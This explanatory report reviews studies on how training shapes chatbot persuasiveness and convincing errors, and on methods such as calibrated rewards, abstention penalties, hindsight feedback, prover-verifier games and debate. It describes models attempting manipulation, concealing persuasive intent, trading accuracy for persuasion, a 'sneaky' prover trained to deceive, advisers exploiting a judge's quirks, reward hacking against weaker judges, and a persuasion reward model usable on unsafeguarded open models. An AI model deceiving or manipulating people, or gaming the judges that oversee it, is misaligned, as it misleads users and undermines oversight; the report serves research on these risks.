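According to Kowal and colleagues, Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro found that the model attempted manipulation more often than earlier ones, but found no evidence that it succeeded more. They point out that the odds of changing a participant's belief had roughly doubled on average since Gemini 2.5, but the error bars were too wide for the test to establish a difference. They think a real increase is the most likely explanation, but the data are also consistent with no increase.

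Refusals can also lower a model's persuasion score, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. They were not a problem in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, because the chatbots refused to argue their side in only one conversation.

### Whether errors have become more convincing

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared models within several families. Tasks that people found easy were generally easier for the models too. But the larger and more heavily trained models still made mistakes at every level of difficulty, and people couldn't be sure of spotting them even on easy tasks. Early models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while later ones more often gave plausible wrong answers. On hard questions, human supervisors frequently overlooked these errors.

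The argument about RLHF predicts this pattern, but the models date from 2024 or earlier. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) followed up on easy tasks by removing faulty and ambiguous questions from a set of simple benchmarks. Almost every leading model of the time still made mistakes on almost every benchmark. The study counted errors but did not test whether people believed them.

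Two quantities can move in opposite directions here. The share of all answers that are convincing errors is

share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers that people accept

Suppose an older model is wrong 20% of the time and people accept half of its wrong answers, so 10% of its answers are convincing errors. A newer model is wrong 8% of the time and people accept three-quarters of its wrong answers, so 6% of its answers are convincing errors. The newer model's errors are harder to catch, but its users end up with fewer false beliefs. A study could make the newer model look better or worse than the older one by reporting only the error rate or only the acceptance rate.

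In a later study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people were largely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the other side had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion, and with a sense of having learned a lot, about as strongly as accurate ones were. Accuracy varied widely, with some models more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less. But nobody ran the same test on earlier generations, so these results don't show a trend across generations.

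A chatbot's errors may matter less when people use it to look something up. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an experiment that compared chatbots with ordinary internet searches on political issues. Chatbots and searches increased belief in accurate information, and reduced belief in misinformation, by almost the same amount. The institute adds that other studies have reached different conclusions.

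Using language models as judges would make it cheaper to track convincing errors, but a judge may miss the very errors it is supposed to detect. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training methods, reports that the convincing errors a model learns from one model judge can also fool judges from other model families. A useful series would ask successive models the same questions and have people judge the answers within a fixed time limit. No such series seems to exist for models released since 2024.

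### Why a trend doesn't identify its cause

Even a clear rise in persuasiveness across generations would not show that RLHF caused it. Claude 3 Opus was more capable than Claude 1.3, and developers usually change a model's size, pretraining data and several stages of post-training between generations, so comparing finished models measures the combined effect of these changes.

Suppose a new model shifts opinion by 9 points and its predecessor by 6. Greater size might account for all 3 extra points. Or size and better data might have added 5 points while RLHF took away 2, perhaps because raters disliked pushy replies. Both explanations predict the same difference, and testing more generations doesn't separate them if size, data and training keep changing together.

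It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour why it makes more factual claims. It may do so because it learned more facts in pretraining, because raters preferred long, detailed answers, or because the person who wrote the prompt asked for facts, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. In experiments with 76,977 people, the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators isolated the effect of size by giving open models of different sizes the same post-training, but they could not do this with the developers' own models.

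To isolate the effect of RLHF, researchers would have to train two copies of the same pretrained model, one with RLHF and one without, and keep everything else the same. They would then randomly assign people to talk to one of the copies, with the same instructions and length limit for both. To measure convincing errors, they would also need to use questions with known answers and allow the model to answer "I don't know".

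## How much of the gain comes from post-training

Outsiders can't train two copies of a commercial model that differ only in RLHF, but they can give open models identical post-training and vary their size, compare two versions of one commercial model, or add a reward for persuasion and measure what changes. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators, uses all three methods.

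The 76,977 participants in these experiments were 42,357 UK adults, some of whom took part more than once. Each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for up to ten turns, and rated it again. The policies covered 707 issues, such as whether the UK should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The models had instructions to argue for the policy without revealing that they were trying to persuade. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

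### The effect of size

To isolate the effect of size, the researchers took ten open models that had only been pretrained and fine-tuned them all on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, shifted opinion by 1.2 points, and the largest, with 405 billion, by 8.7. Each tenfold increase in the computing used for pretraining added about 1.8 points among these models, and about 1.6 across all the models, including those that developers had post-trained themselves. Among open models, the share of accurate claims also rose by about 5 points for each tenfold increase in computing.

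Size predicted much less among the models that developers had post-trained, with an estimated gain of 0.3 points for each tenfold increase in size (95% interval −1.2 to 1.9). In the second of the three experiments, GPT-3.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o both shifted opinion by about 8.5 points, although GPT-4o had used roughly 15 times as much computing, according to outside estimates.

### Two versions of GPT-4o

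The third experiment included two versions of GPT-4o. The August 2024 version shifted opinion by 8.6 points and the 27 March 2025 version by 11.8. (The newer version is not the over-agreeable update that OpenAI released and withdrew that April, while the experiment was running.) When Hackenburg and colleagues also counted conversations in which a separate reward model helped to choose the replies, the gap between the versions was 3.5 points. The newer version's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

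The researchers compare the 3.5-point gap between two versions released less than eight months apart with the predicted gain from size. If a tenfold increase in computing adds 1.59 points, a model would need about 160 times as much computing to gain 3.5. Because the 1.59 estimate is uncertain, the true figure could be anywhere from about 44 to 1,900 times. Even at the low end of that range, the gap is large compared with what developers could expect from a bigger model.

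The comparison favours post-training somewhat, because it sets the largest gap Hackenburg and colleagues found between two such versions against an average gain from model size. It also relies on the two versions having the same pretraining. The researchers treat post-training as the only difference, but their evidence is an outside estimate of the computing used, and they describe developers' methods as opaque. Even if they are right, the gap could come from training on human preferences, new examples, verifiable rewards or some mixture of these.

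The researchers also tested two versions of Qwen1.5-72B, an open model of known size from the Chinese company Alibaba. One version had their own simple fine-tuning and the other had Alibaba's post-training. Their version shifted opinion by 6.3 points and Alibaba's by 8.7, a gap of 2.4. Alibaba's version was also more accurate, with 82% of its claims accurate compared with 74%. Better post-training can therefore make a model more persuasive without making it less accurate, so GPT-4o's loss of accuracy was not inevitable.

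### A reward for persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues also built a reward model that predicts persuasion instead of approval. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much a participant's opinion would eventually change. At each turn of a new conversation, a language model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw the one that the reward model scored highest. This selection did not change the model that wrote the replies. Researchers have used the same method to study sycophancy, but with a different score.

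For comparison, they fine-tuned open models to imitate about 9,000 conversations in which the participant's opinion had moved further than expected from that person's background and starting view. The table gives the average effect of each method on two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

| Method | Shift in opinion | Claims per conversation | Share of claims accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
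| Choosing replies with the persuasion reward model | +2.32 points | +1.15 | −2.22 points |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +0.42 | +4.89 points |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when the reward model chose its replies. Someone with modest resources could therefore get a persuasive system from a small open model that has none of a commercial developer's safeguards.

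The reward model helped commercial models much less, adding 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to select from. This agrees with the covariance result from the theory of RLHF, since a reward can't select for a trait if the candidate replies don't differ in it.

Choosing among 12 replies is also mild optimisation. A reply that a model writes once in a hundred attempts appears in only 11% of sets of 12, so the reward model can rarely select it. Reinforcement learning could make the same reply common. Training on this reward may therefore produce a much larger gain than 2.32 points, and a much larger loss of accuracy.

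The fine-tuning result has two likely explanations. First, how far one person's opinion moves in one conversation depends on much besides the argument, so choosing conversations by this measure may yield arguments not much better than average. Second, GPT-4o wrote about three-quarters of the conversations the researchers could choose from. Its claims were more accurate than Llama's, so a Llama model that learned to imitate them could become more accurate without becoming more persuasive.

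### When fine-tuning worked and preference training did not

A smaller study, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite pattern. In it, 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico. A control group read neutral texts, and the other participants read texts tailored to their personal profiles. The tailored texts were written by GPT-4 or by a version of Llama 3.1 8B after one, two or three stages of training.

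The first stage used text from conspiracy websites because the model still refused to write persuasively after an earlier modification designed to reduce refusals. The second stage fine-tuned the model on arguments from Anthropic's 2024 persuasion study. The third used identity preference optimisation, a variant of DPO, on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed its reader's view much more than the other.

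Fine-tuning on arguments made the model 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive than conspiracy training alone did, and preference training added only 0.03. With about 175 people in each group, the 95% interval for the gain from preference training runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24, so the study can't rule out a worthwhile gain. Dalmiere and colleagues warn that the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two versions are equally persuasive.

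Several differences in method could explain why the two studies disagree:

- **The starting point.** The gain of 0.30 is relative to a model whose latest training was on conspiracy websites. Fine-tuning may have taught it to write an ordinary argument, which the models in the larger study could already do.
- **The preference data.** Dalmiere and colleagues made their preference pairs from the same arguments that they had used for fine-tuning, so the last stage had little new to teach. With only three readers per argument, it is also hard to tell a good argument from an easily persuaded reader. The *Science* study trained its reward model on tens of thousands of conversations.
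- **The strength of the training.** The preference stage used a learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, at least ten times lower than the fine-tuning stage did. It also ran for fewer passes through the data. It may simply have changed the model very little.
- **The format.** Participants in the smaller study read fixed texts. In the larger one, the reward model could choose a new reply each time the person raised an objection.

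The two methods also use preferences differently. The *Science* study's reward model compared finished replies and discarded all but one. Identity preference optimisation adjusts the model that writes them, by minimising the average over all pairs of

( log-ratio of the better argument − log-ratio of the worse argument − 1/(2τ) )²

where each log-ratio measures how much more likely an argument has become since this stage began, and τ sets the target. Once the better argument has gained the target amount on the worse one, further movement raises the error. This prevents the model from drifting too far, but it also limits how much it can gain from a reliable preference.

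Other results in the smaller study are puzzling. GPT-4's tailored arguments moved opinion no further than the neutral texts, whereas models of that generation were clearly persuasive in most other experiments. In a follow-up regression, GPT-4 was much more persuasive than the neutral texts for people with a typical starting opinion, although the two groups had almost identical averages. The study is therefore weak evidence that preference training doesn't increase persuasion, and somewhat better evidence that imitation alone can increase it, at least in a model that starts out weak.

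### Persuading without being asked

Training can also change how often a model tries to persuade. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small chat model, on arguments from the same Anthropic dataset. They removed the arguments that Anthropic had asked models to write deceptively, leaving about a thousand on harmless topics. They then ran Kowal and colleagues' test of persuasion attempts, in which a simulated user doubts each claim, but left out the instruction to persuade.

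| Type of claim | Attempts before fine-tuning | Attempts after |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Controversial issues | 78% | 77% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |

The model typically acknowledged several perspectives before fine-tuning, but often defended one side afterwards. For example, when a user preferred bottled juice, the original model wrote that both kinds had advantages, while the fine-tuned model wrote that fresh juice was "simply unparalleled". Imitating one-sided examples can therefore be enough to produce one-sided answers, even without a reward for approval.

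Chang and colleagues also tried steering the original model, which means adding a pattern associated with some trait to its internal activity while it writes. In this study, only changes to the model's weights reliably increased its attempts to persuade; steering it towards evil, sycophancy, making things up or persuasion itself did not.

The model may have learned to defend whatever claim comes up in a conversation, because in every fine-tuning example the user's message was a claim and the response argued for it. That would explain the rise in arguments for conspiracy theories without a general tendency to try to change people's minds. The test counted only arguments *for* the claim, so it would not have detected more forceful arguments against conspiracy theories. The experiment covered only one small model and one dataset.

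### More claims, more false claims

In the *Science* study, the most persuasive models made many factual claims in their replies. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of several instructions. Telling them to rely on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from political campaigning, appealing to a person's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, did worse than just telling the models to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

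GPT-4o, with access to web search, rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims and judged 81% of them accurate. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Each cell in the table gives the figure for all the other instructions, followed by the figure for the instruction to rely on information.

| Model | Shift in opinion | Claims per conversation | Share of claims accurate |
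|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.5 → 10.4 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 → 15.4 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% |
| Grok-3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% |

The instruction to rely on information made every model more persuasive and less accurate, and increased the number of claims it made. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion, and for 75% among models that developers had post-trained. In the conversations the researchers expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, instruction and other settings, opinion moved by 15.9 points and 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 9.4 points and 16% on average across all conversations.

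This pattern could mean that false claims themselves persuade people, or that a model that makes more claims gets more of them wrong. The second explanation fits the evidence better. Grok-3 made the most claims and was the least accurate, yet it was no more persuasive than the older GPT-4o. In another test, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. It did not become more persuasive, but the test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points.

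The researchers also compared all the combinations of model, instruction and training by fitting the equation

average shift in opinion = a × number of claims + b × number of inaccurate claims + constant

An accurate claim then adds *a* points of persuasion and an inaccurate one adds *a* + *b*. If *b* is zero, false claims persuade as well as true ones. In the third experiment, *a* was 0.31 and *b* was −0.30, so an accurate claim was associated with 0.31 more points and an inaccurate one with almost none. *b* was not significantly above zero in any of the experiments.

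These are averages over whole groups of conversations, so they don't show how individual listeners react to a false claim. In the later experiments with champion debaters, inaccurate claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, which would put *b* near zero. Neither result suggests that lying makes a model more persuasive than telling the truth. But if false claims don't make a model less persuasive, rewarding it for persuasion doesn't train it to check its facts.

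### Whether persuasion by evidence is a problem

One could argue that these models are doing what a good persuader should. They changed people's minds more with facts than with psychological techniques, and people ought to change their minds when they learn something relevant. When it wasn't instructed to rely on facts, the newer GPT-4o made roughly 7 accurate claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 3 for the older version.

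That defence of persuasion by evidence is fair in general, but it applies less well to these conversations. The newer GPT-4o also made about 2 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 0.3 for the older version. When told to rely on facts, it made about 10. At 28 claims in a conversation of average length, listeners would have had about 20 seconds to consider each one, and less if they wanted to reply, so they may have been responding more to the amount of evidence than to its quality.

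Even accurate facts can mislead when someone has chosen them to support one side. The models had to argue for whichever policy they were assigned, and a capable model can find supporting facts for almost any policy, so by the Bayesian standard a list of such facts is weak evidence. But the models were told to hide that they were trying to persuade, so listeners may not have known to discount the facts they heard.

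A better test would ask people a question with a known answer and have the model argue for the correct answer with some people and a wrong one with others. If evidence is what persuades people, the model should be much more persuasive when it argues for the correct answer. The policies in the *Science* study had no correct answers, so its experiments couldn't measure this.

### From a reward for persuasion to a reward for approval

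Results with the persuasion reward model show that optimising for opinion change increases it. RLHF optimises for approval instead, and in the eight-week experiment with a covert chatbot, a public reward model gave openly persuasive replies lower scores.

However, the two rewards overlap. After each conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot". In the open models, choosing replies for persuasiveness raised agreement by 3.3 points out of 100. Participants also felt they had learned more from the newer GPT-4o than from the older one, even though the newer one was less accurate.

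The covariance result suggests that rewarding a model for making people feel informed should also make it somewhat more persuasive, at least under light optimisation, even if nobody asks for persuasion. Covariance is symmetric, so if persuasive replies tend to make people feel informed, then replies that make people feel informed tend to be persuasive. The size of this effect in RLHF depends on how closely persuasiveness and feeling informed are related, and on whether raters reward feeling informed over everything else they care about, including correctness and brevity.

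The researchers already have the data to test this. Their participants also rated how enjoyable each conversation was, how strong the arguments were and how well the model had understood them, and could give individual messages a thumbs up. The researchers could train a second reward model only on these signs of approval and use it to choose replies as they did with the first. If those replies shifted opinion further than replies chosen at random, that would be direct evidence that rewarding approval selects for persuasion.

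## Training signals that reward checking

If training on approval favours persuasion, developers can try to change what they reward. Researchers have tried adjusting the reward for how sure the model claims to be, letting the judge find out more before deciding, and rewarding the model separately for admitting its faults. A reward that depends on a judge's opinion still favours answers that persuade the judge, so it matters which person or model is the judge.

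| Method | What changes | What decides the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated reward model | Stated confidence raises the score of good answers only | Raters' recorded choices |
| Scoring-rule reward | Misjudged confidence costs reward | An answer key |
| Penalty for wrong answers | "I don't know" beats a bad guess | An answer key |
| Hindsight feedback | The rater learns what came of the advice | A rater, or a model imitating one |
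| Prover–verifier game | A solution must be correct and convince a weaker model | An answer key and the weaker model |
| Debate | A second model argues the other side | A judge |
| Confession | Admitting a fault costs nothing | A reward model that reads the admission |

A persuasive wrong answer is still marked wrong when it is graded against an answer key, but most questions don't have one. The evidence on these methods comes from small open models and experimental versions of commercial ones, and developers have published little about using them in public chatbots.

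### Correcting the reward model

The argument's third premise is that a reward model learns its raters' preference for confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this by adding a random confidence score to the end of answers from a standard test set. When two copies of an answer differed only in this score, reward models consistently preferred the copy with a score of 7 to 10 over the one with 0 to 3, whether the answer was good or bad. The researchers also found that models state higher confidence after RLHF than before.

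They tried two corrections. One trains the reward model on extra comparisons, in which a good answer should score higher with high confidence and a bad answer should score higher with low confidence. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores:

adjusted reward = r + 2 · (r − r_avg) · (s − 0.5)

Here r is the answer's score with the confidence statement removed, r_avg is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8 if the model claims to be 90% sure and loses 0.8 if it claims to be 10% sure. For an answer 1 point below average, the gain and loss are reversed.

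On a test of common-sense questions, the adjustment reduced Llama 3 8B's calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, from 17 percentage points to 5. Accuracy stayed at about 77%. The adjustment helped much less where the model was weak. On school mathematics problems that the model had to answer without working them out, its accuracy was about 10% and its calibration error was still 80 points.

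Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF makes calibration worse, but their results for Llama 3 8B are mixed. Its calibration error fell after RLHF in nine of twelve comparisons, probably because the model became more accurate while its confidence stayed high.

The adjustment also gives a model no incentive to state moderate confidence. It is linear in s, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 100% confidence when its expected score is above average and 0% when it is below. More seriously, neither correction uses an answer key, so both still treat the answers raters tend to choose as good. If a convincing error scores above average, the adjustment rewards the model for stating it confidently.

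### Paying for accurate confidence

With an answer key, a developer can reward confidence that matches the facts. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and used the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right.

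| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

If p is the chance that the model's answer is right and q is the confidence it states, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, so the model earns the most by stating its confidence honestly. This property makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. When q equals p, the reward is p², which grows with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right.

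A check can raise this reward without raising a plain correctness reward. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a check can't correct any of its answers but can sort them into two equal groups, one 90% right and the other 30% right. The correctness reward stays the same because the model still gets 60% right. With the Brier term, the average reward rises from 0.36 to 0.45, because the model can now state 90% confidence in one group and 30% in the other, instead of 60% in every answer.

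Some proper scoring rules would reward deliberate errors. The logarithmic score, for example, penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what turned out to be true. If this score replaced the Brier term, a model that is 50% sure and says so would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It would receive 0 if it instead gave an answer it knew to be wrong and stated 0% confidence. Deliberate errors would score higher whenever the model was less than about 65% sure. Damani and colleagues prove that a suitably scaled rule avoids this problem if its penalties are bounded, as the Brier score's are.

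They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small pretrained model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so doubt was often justified. They also tested the model on six other sets of questions, from trivia to mathematics.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other questions: accuracy | Other questions: calibration error |
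|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term nearly eliminated miscalibration on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. Instructing the model trained only on correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence helped far less, reducing its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34.

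An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. The reward also depends only on the answer and the confidence score after it. The explanation can still sound as certain as before, so a reader who skips the score gains little.

### Charging for wrong answers

Mohamadi and colleagues, who found that leading models ignore warnings about penalties, also tried putting the penalty into training. In their method, Reinforced Hesitation, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ, a price that the developer chooses. If the model's answer has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

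p − λ(1 − p)

The model should answer when this is greater than 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + λ) > λ, so the rule is to answer only when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50% and a penalty of 10 at 91%.

The researchers first trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, about 15% of its answers were wrong. With a penalty of 1, fewer than 2% were wrong, and the model declined to answer about 60% of the harder puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones.

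Higher penalties made training less stable. With a penalty of 10, the model temporarily declined 97% of the easy puzzles before it learned to answer most of them again. With a penalty of 20, it eventually declined everything. A likely reason is that once all the sampled replies are "I don't know", they all earn 0 and the training algorithm has no better reply to reinforce.

For a 4-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics problems, a penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and right answers by about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model declined 34% of the problems and its right answers fell from 89% to about 63%. Per hundred problems, it avoided about 9 errors but lost 26 right answers, which might be acceptable in a medical tool but would make a homework helper tiresome to use.

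The developer has to choose the penalty for wrong answers before training. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model to adapt to whatever penalty the prompt stated, the rate at which it declined to answer varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across models trained separately with different penalties. A model that states its confidence avoids this problem in principle, since each user can apply a different threshold. But when the two approaches were compared on the mathematics problems, the models trained to abstain outscored one trained to state its confidence in every setting where errors carried a penalty.

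### Rating advice after the outcome

Advice often has consequences that can be simulated, even though there is rarely an answer key to check it against. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a shopping task like the one in their work on machine bullshit, where an assistant knows product details that the customer can't see. In ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the assistant when the conversation ends. In their method, the evaluator rates the assistant after a language model has simulated what the customer buys and whether it has the feature they need.

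Rating the assistant after a simulated purchase addresses the problem that raters can't check its claims. If the simulator works from the facts rather than the assistant's claims, a false claim can affect what the customer buys but not how the product turns out, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes.

The researchers compared the two methods by having 200 people shop with help from a Llama 3 8B model trained with one or the other. They scored each decision −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one.

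| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People at first rated the two assistants equally well, although one left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. A developer looking only at these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant.

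All the feedback during training came from a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, which played the customer, simulated the outcome and supplied the ratings. Shopping also suits the method unusually well, because a customer can tell whether a product has the feature by looking at it. The consequences of career advice may take years to appear, and a simulator's mistakes in predicting them would become part of the reward.

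Hindsight ratings can miss bad advice even in a shopping task. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so their second rating couldn't reveal whether the assistant had wrongly discouraged them from buying. A chatbot that talks users out of a booking to hide a failed tool could go undetected for the same reason. Even an evaluator who sees a bad outcome might accept the assistant's excuse that nobody could have foreseen it.

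### Solutions that a weaker model can check

A developer can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether each one is correct. The prover earns reward for solutions that convince the verifier, but they must be correct when it plays the helpful role and wrong when it plays the sneaky role.

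The prover and verifier take turns to train. The verifier learns from a mixture of helpful and sneaky solutions from earlier rounds, then the prover learns to convince the improved verifier. A solution that fits the prover's role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, however convincing the verifier finds them. A helpful prover therefore gains from persuading the verifier only when its solution is correct.

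Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although no people took part in the game. When the researchers rewarded a prover for correctness alone, it solved more problems, but people found its solutions hard to evaluate. The helpful prover ended up more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

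People became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, whose flaws grew subtler during training. The method therefore produces a model skilled at deceiving people, along with the one the developer wants. It also needs problems with known answers, so that the developer can tell which solutions should get the helpful reward.

### Why an opponent changes what persuasion does

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to judge answers that people can't evaluate alone. Two copies of a model defend different answers, and a judge decides between them. The researchers hoped each copy would expose errors in the other's case that the judge would otherwise miss.

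*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Each question had two possible answers. A tool marked a quotation as verified whenever it matched the story. For comparison, some judges heard from a single adviser, which had to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. The table shows how often judges picked the right answer.

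| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that a preference model predicted the judge would prefer. More persuasive debaters made the language-model judge more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made it less accurate.

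A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how this can happen. The argument for the right answer has a strength of 1.5, and the argument for the wrong answer has a strength of 0.5. A judge who hears one adviser accepts an argument of strength x with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − 1))), and reaches the right verdict 62% of the time. If the adviser learns a rhetorical trick that adds 2 to the strength of any argument, the judge accepts 92% of right answers but also 82% of wrong ones, and accuracy falls to 55%. If the judge always believed the adviser, accuracy would fall to 50%.

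In a debate, the judge compares the two arguments, so only the difference in their strength affects the decision. If both sides use the trick, its effects cancel out, and the judge is right 73% of the time with or without it. Optimising for persuasion then improves accuracy only if it strengthens true arguments more than false ones.

Khan and colleagues found that debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer, and that this advantage grew as they became more persuasive overall. Verified quotations probably explain much of this, because the story usually contains more support for the right answer. The researchers warn that without such quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to find out.

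The single-adviser test is harsher than ordinary use because the adviser had to argue for a wrong answer half of the time, whereas a chatbot normally argues for the answer it rates most likely to be correct. The fall in accuracy is therefore a worst case for the effect of persuasive skill, and it would be smaller with a model that was usually right.

### Training models to debate

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used a variant of DPO to train Llama 3 8B to win debates against copies of itself on the same kind of question, rather than selecting among finished arguments. They fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, on human verdicts because the standard version sided with a lone adviser 72% of the time.

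Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, even though they were rewarded for the judge's confidence in their side, whether or not that side was correct. Training a lone adviser to persuade the same judge left accuracy unchanged. Accuracy had fallen in the earlier experiment, and the difference may be that this judge was less inclined to agree with whoever was speaking.

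Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before training, while trained advisers quoted about 70% fewer, though this drop was barely significant. Nearly all the quotations in the advisers' second speech repeated those in their first. When GPT-4o replaced the original judge, its verdicts on which debaters were strongest had a correlation of 0.98 with the original judge's, compared with 0.51 for advisers. Much of what the advisers learned therefore seems to have exploited the original judge's quirks.

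To find out where debate's advantage comes from, Arnesen and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the arguments:

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser | 68% |
| An adviser for each answer, judged separately, with the verdicts averaged | 72% |
| An adviser for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate in which each side could reply | 77% |

Seven of the nine points came from hearing both sides, before either replied. One-round debates, which contained no replies, led to equally accurate verdicts. This fits poorly with the original case for debate, which relied on each side exposing the other's errors. These small models may not yet be good enough at refutation for it to help.

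Results outside story questions are less consistent. Arnesen and colleagues note that early experiments with short human debates found no benefit, and that a 2024 study with language models found a benefit for reading questions but could not reproduce it for other kinds of task. Some newer support comes from mathematics, where Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2026 that debate training reduced reward hacking in which a policy had learned to fool a weaker judge.

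### Debaters that believe what they argue

Debate works better if lying is harder than telling the truth. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether debaters argue better for positions they hold. They asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, the same moral and political questions several times in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's view was stable. The models then debated these questions with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

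All four models won more often when they defended their own view. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing the writer's view, it rated those against that view as clearer and more relevant. The researchers suggest that arguing for something one doesn't believe may take more elaborate arguments, as lying does for people, but they don't claim to know whether this comparison holds for AI.

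A simpler explanation is that the judge had opinions of its own. The judge chose the same side in about 85% of the debates on a given question, whoever was arguing. Chat models often share opinions, so a debater defending its own view may often have been defending the judge's view too. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage of defending one's own view helps a judge find the truth.

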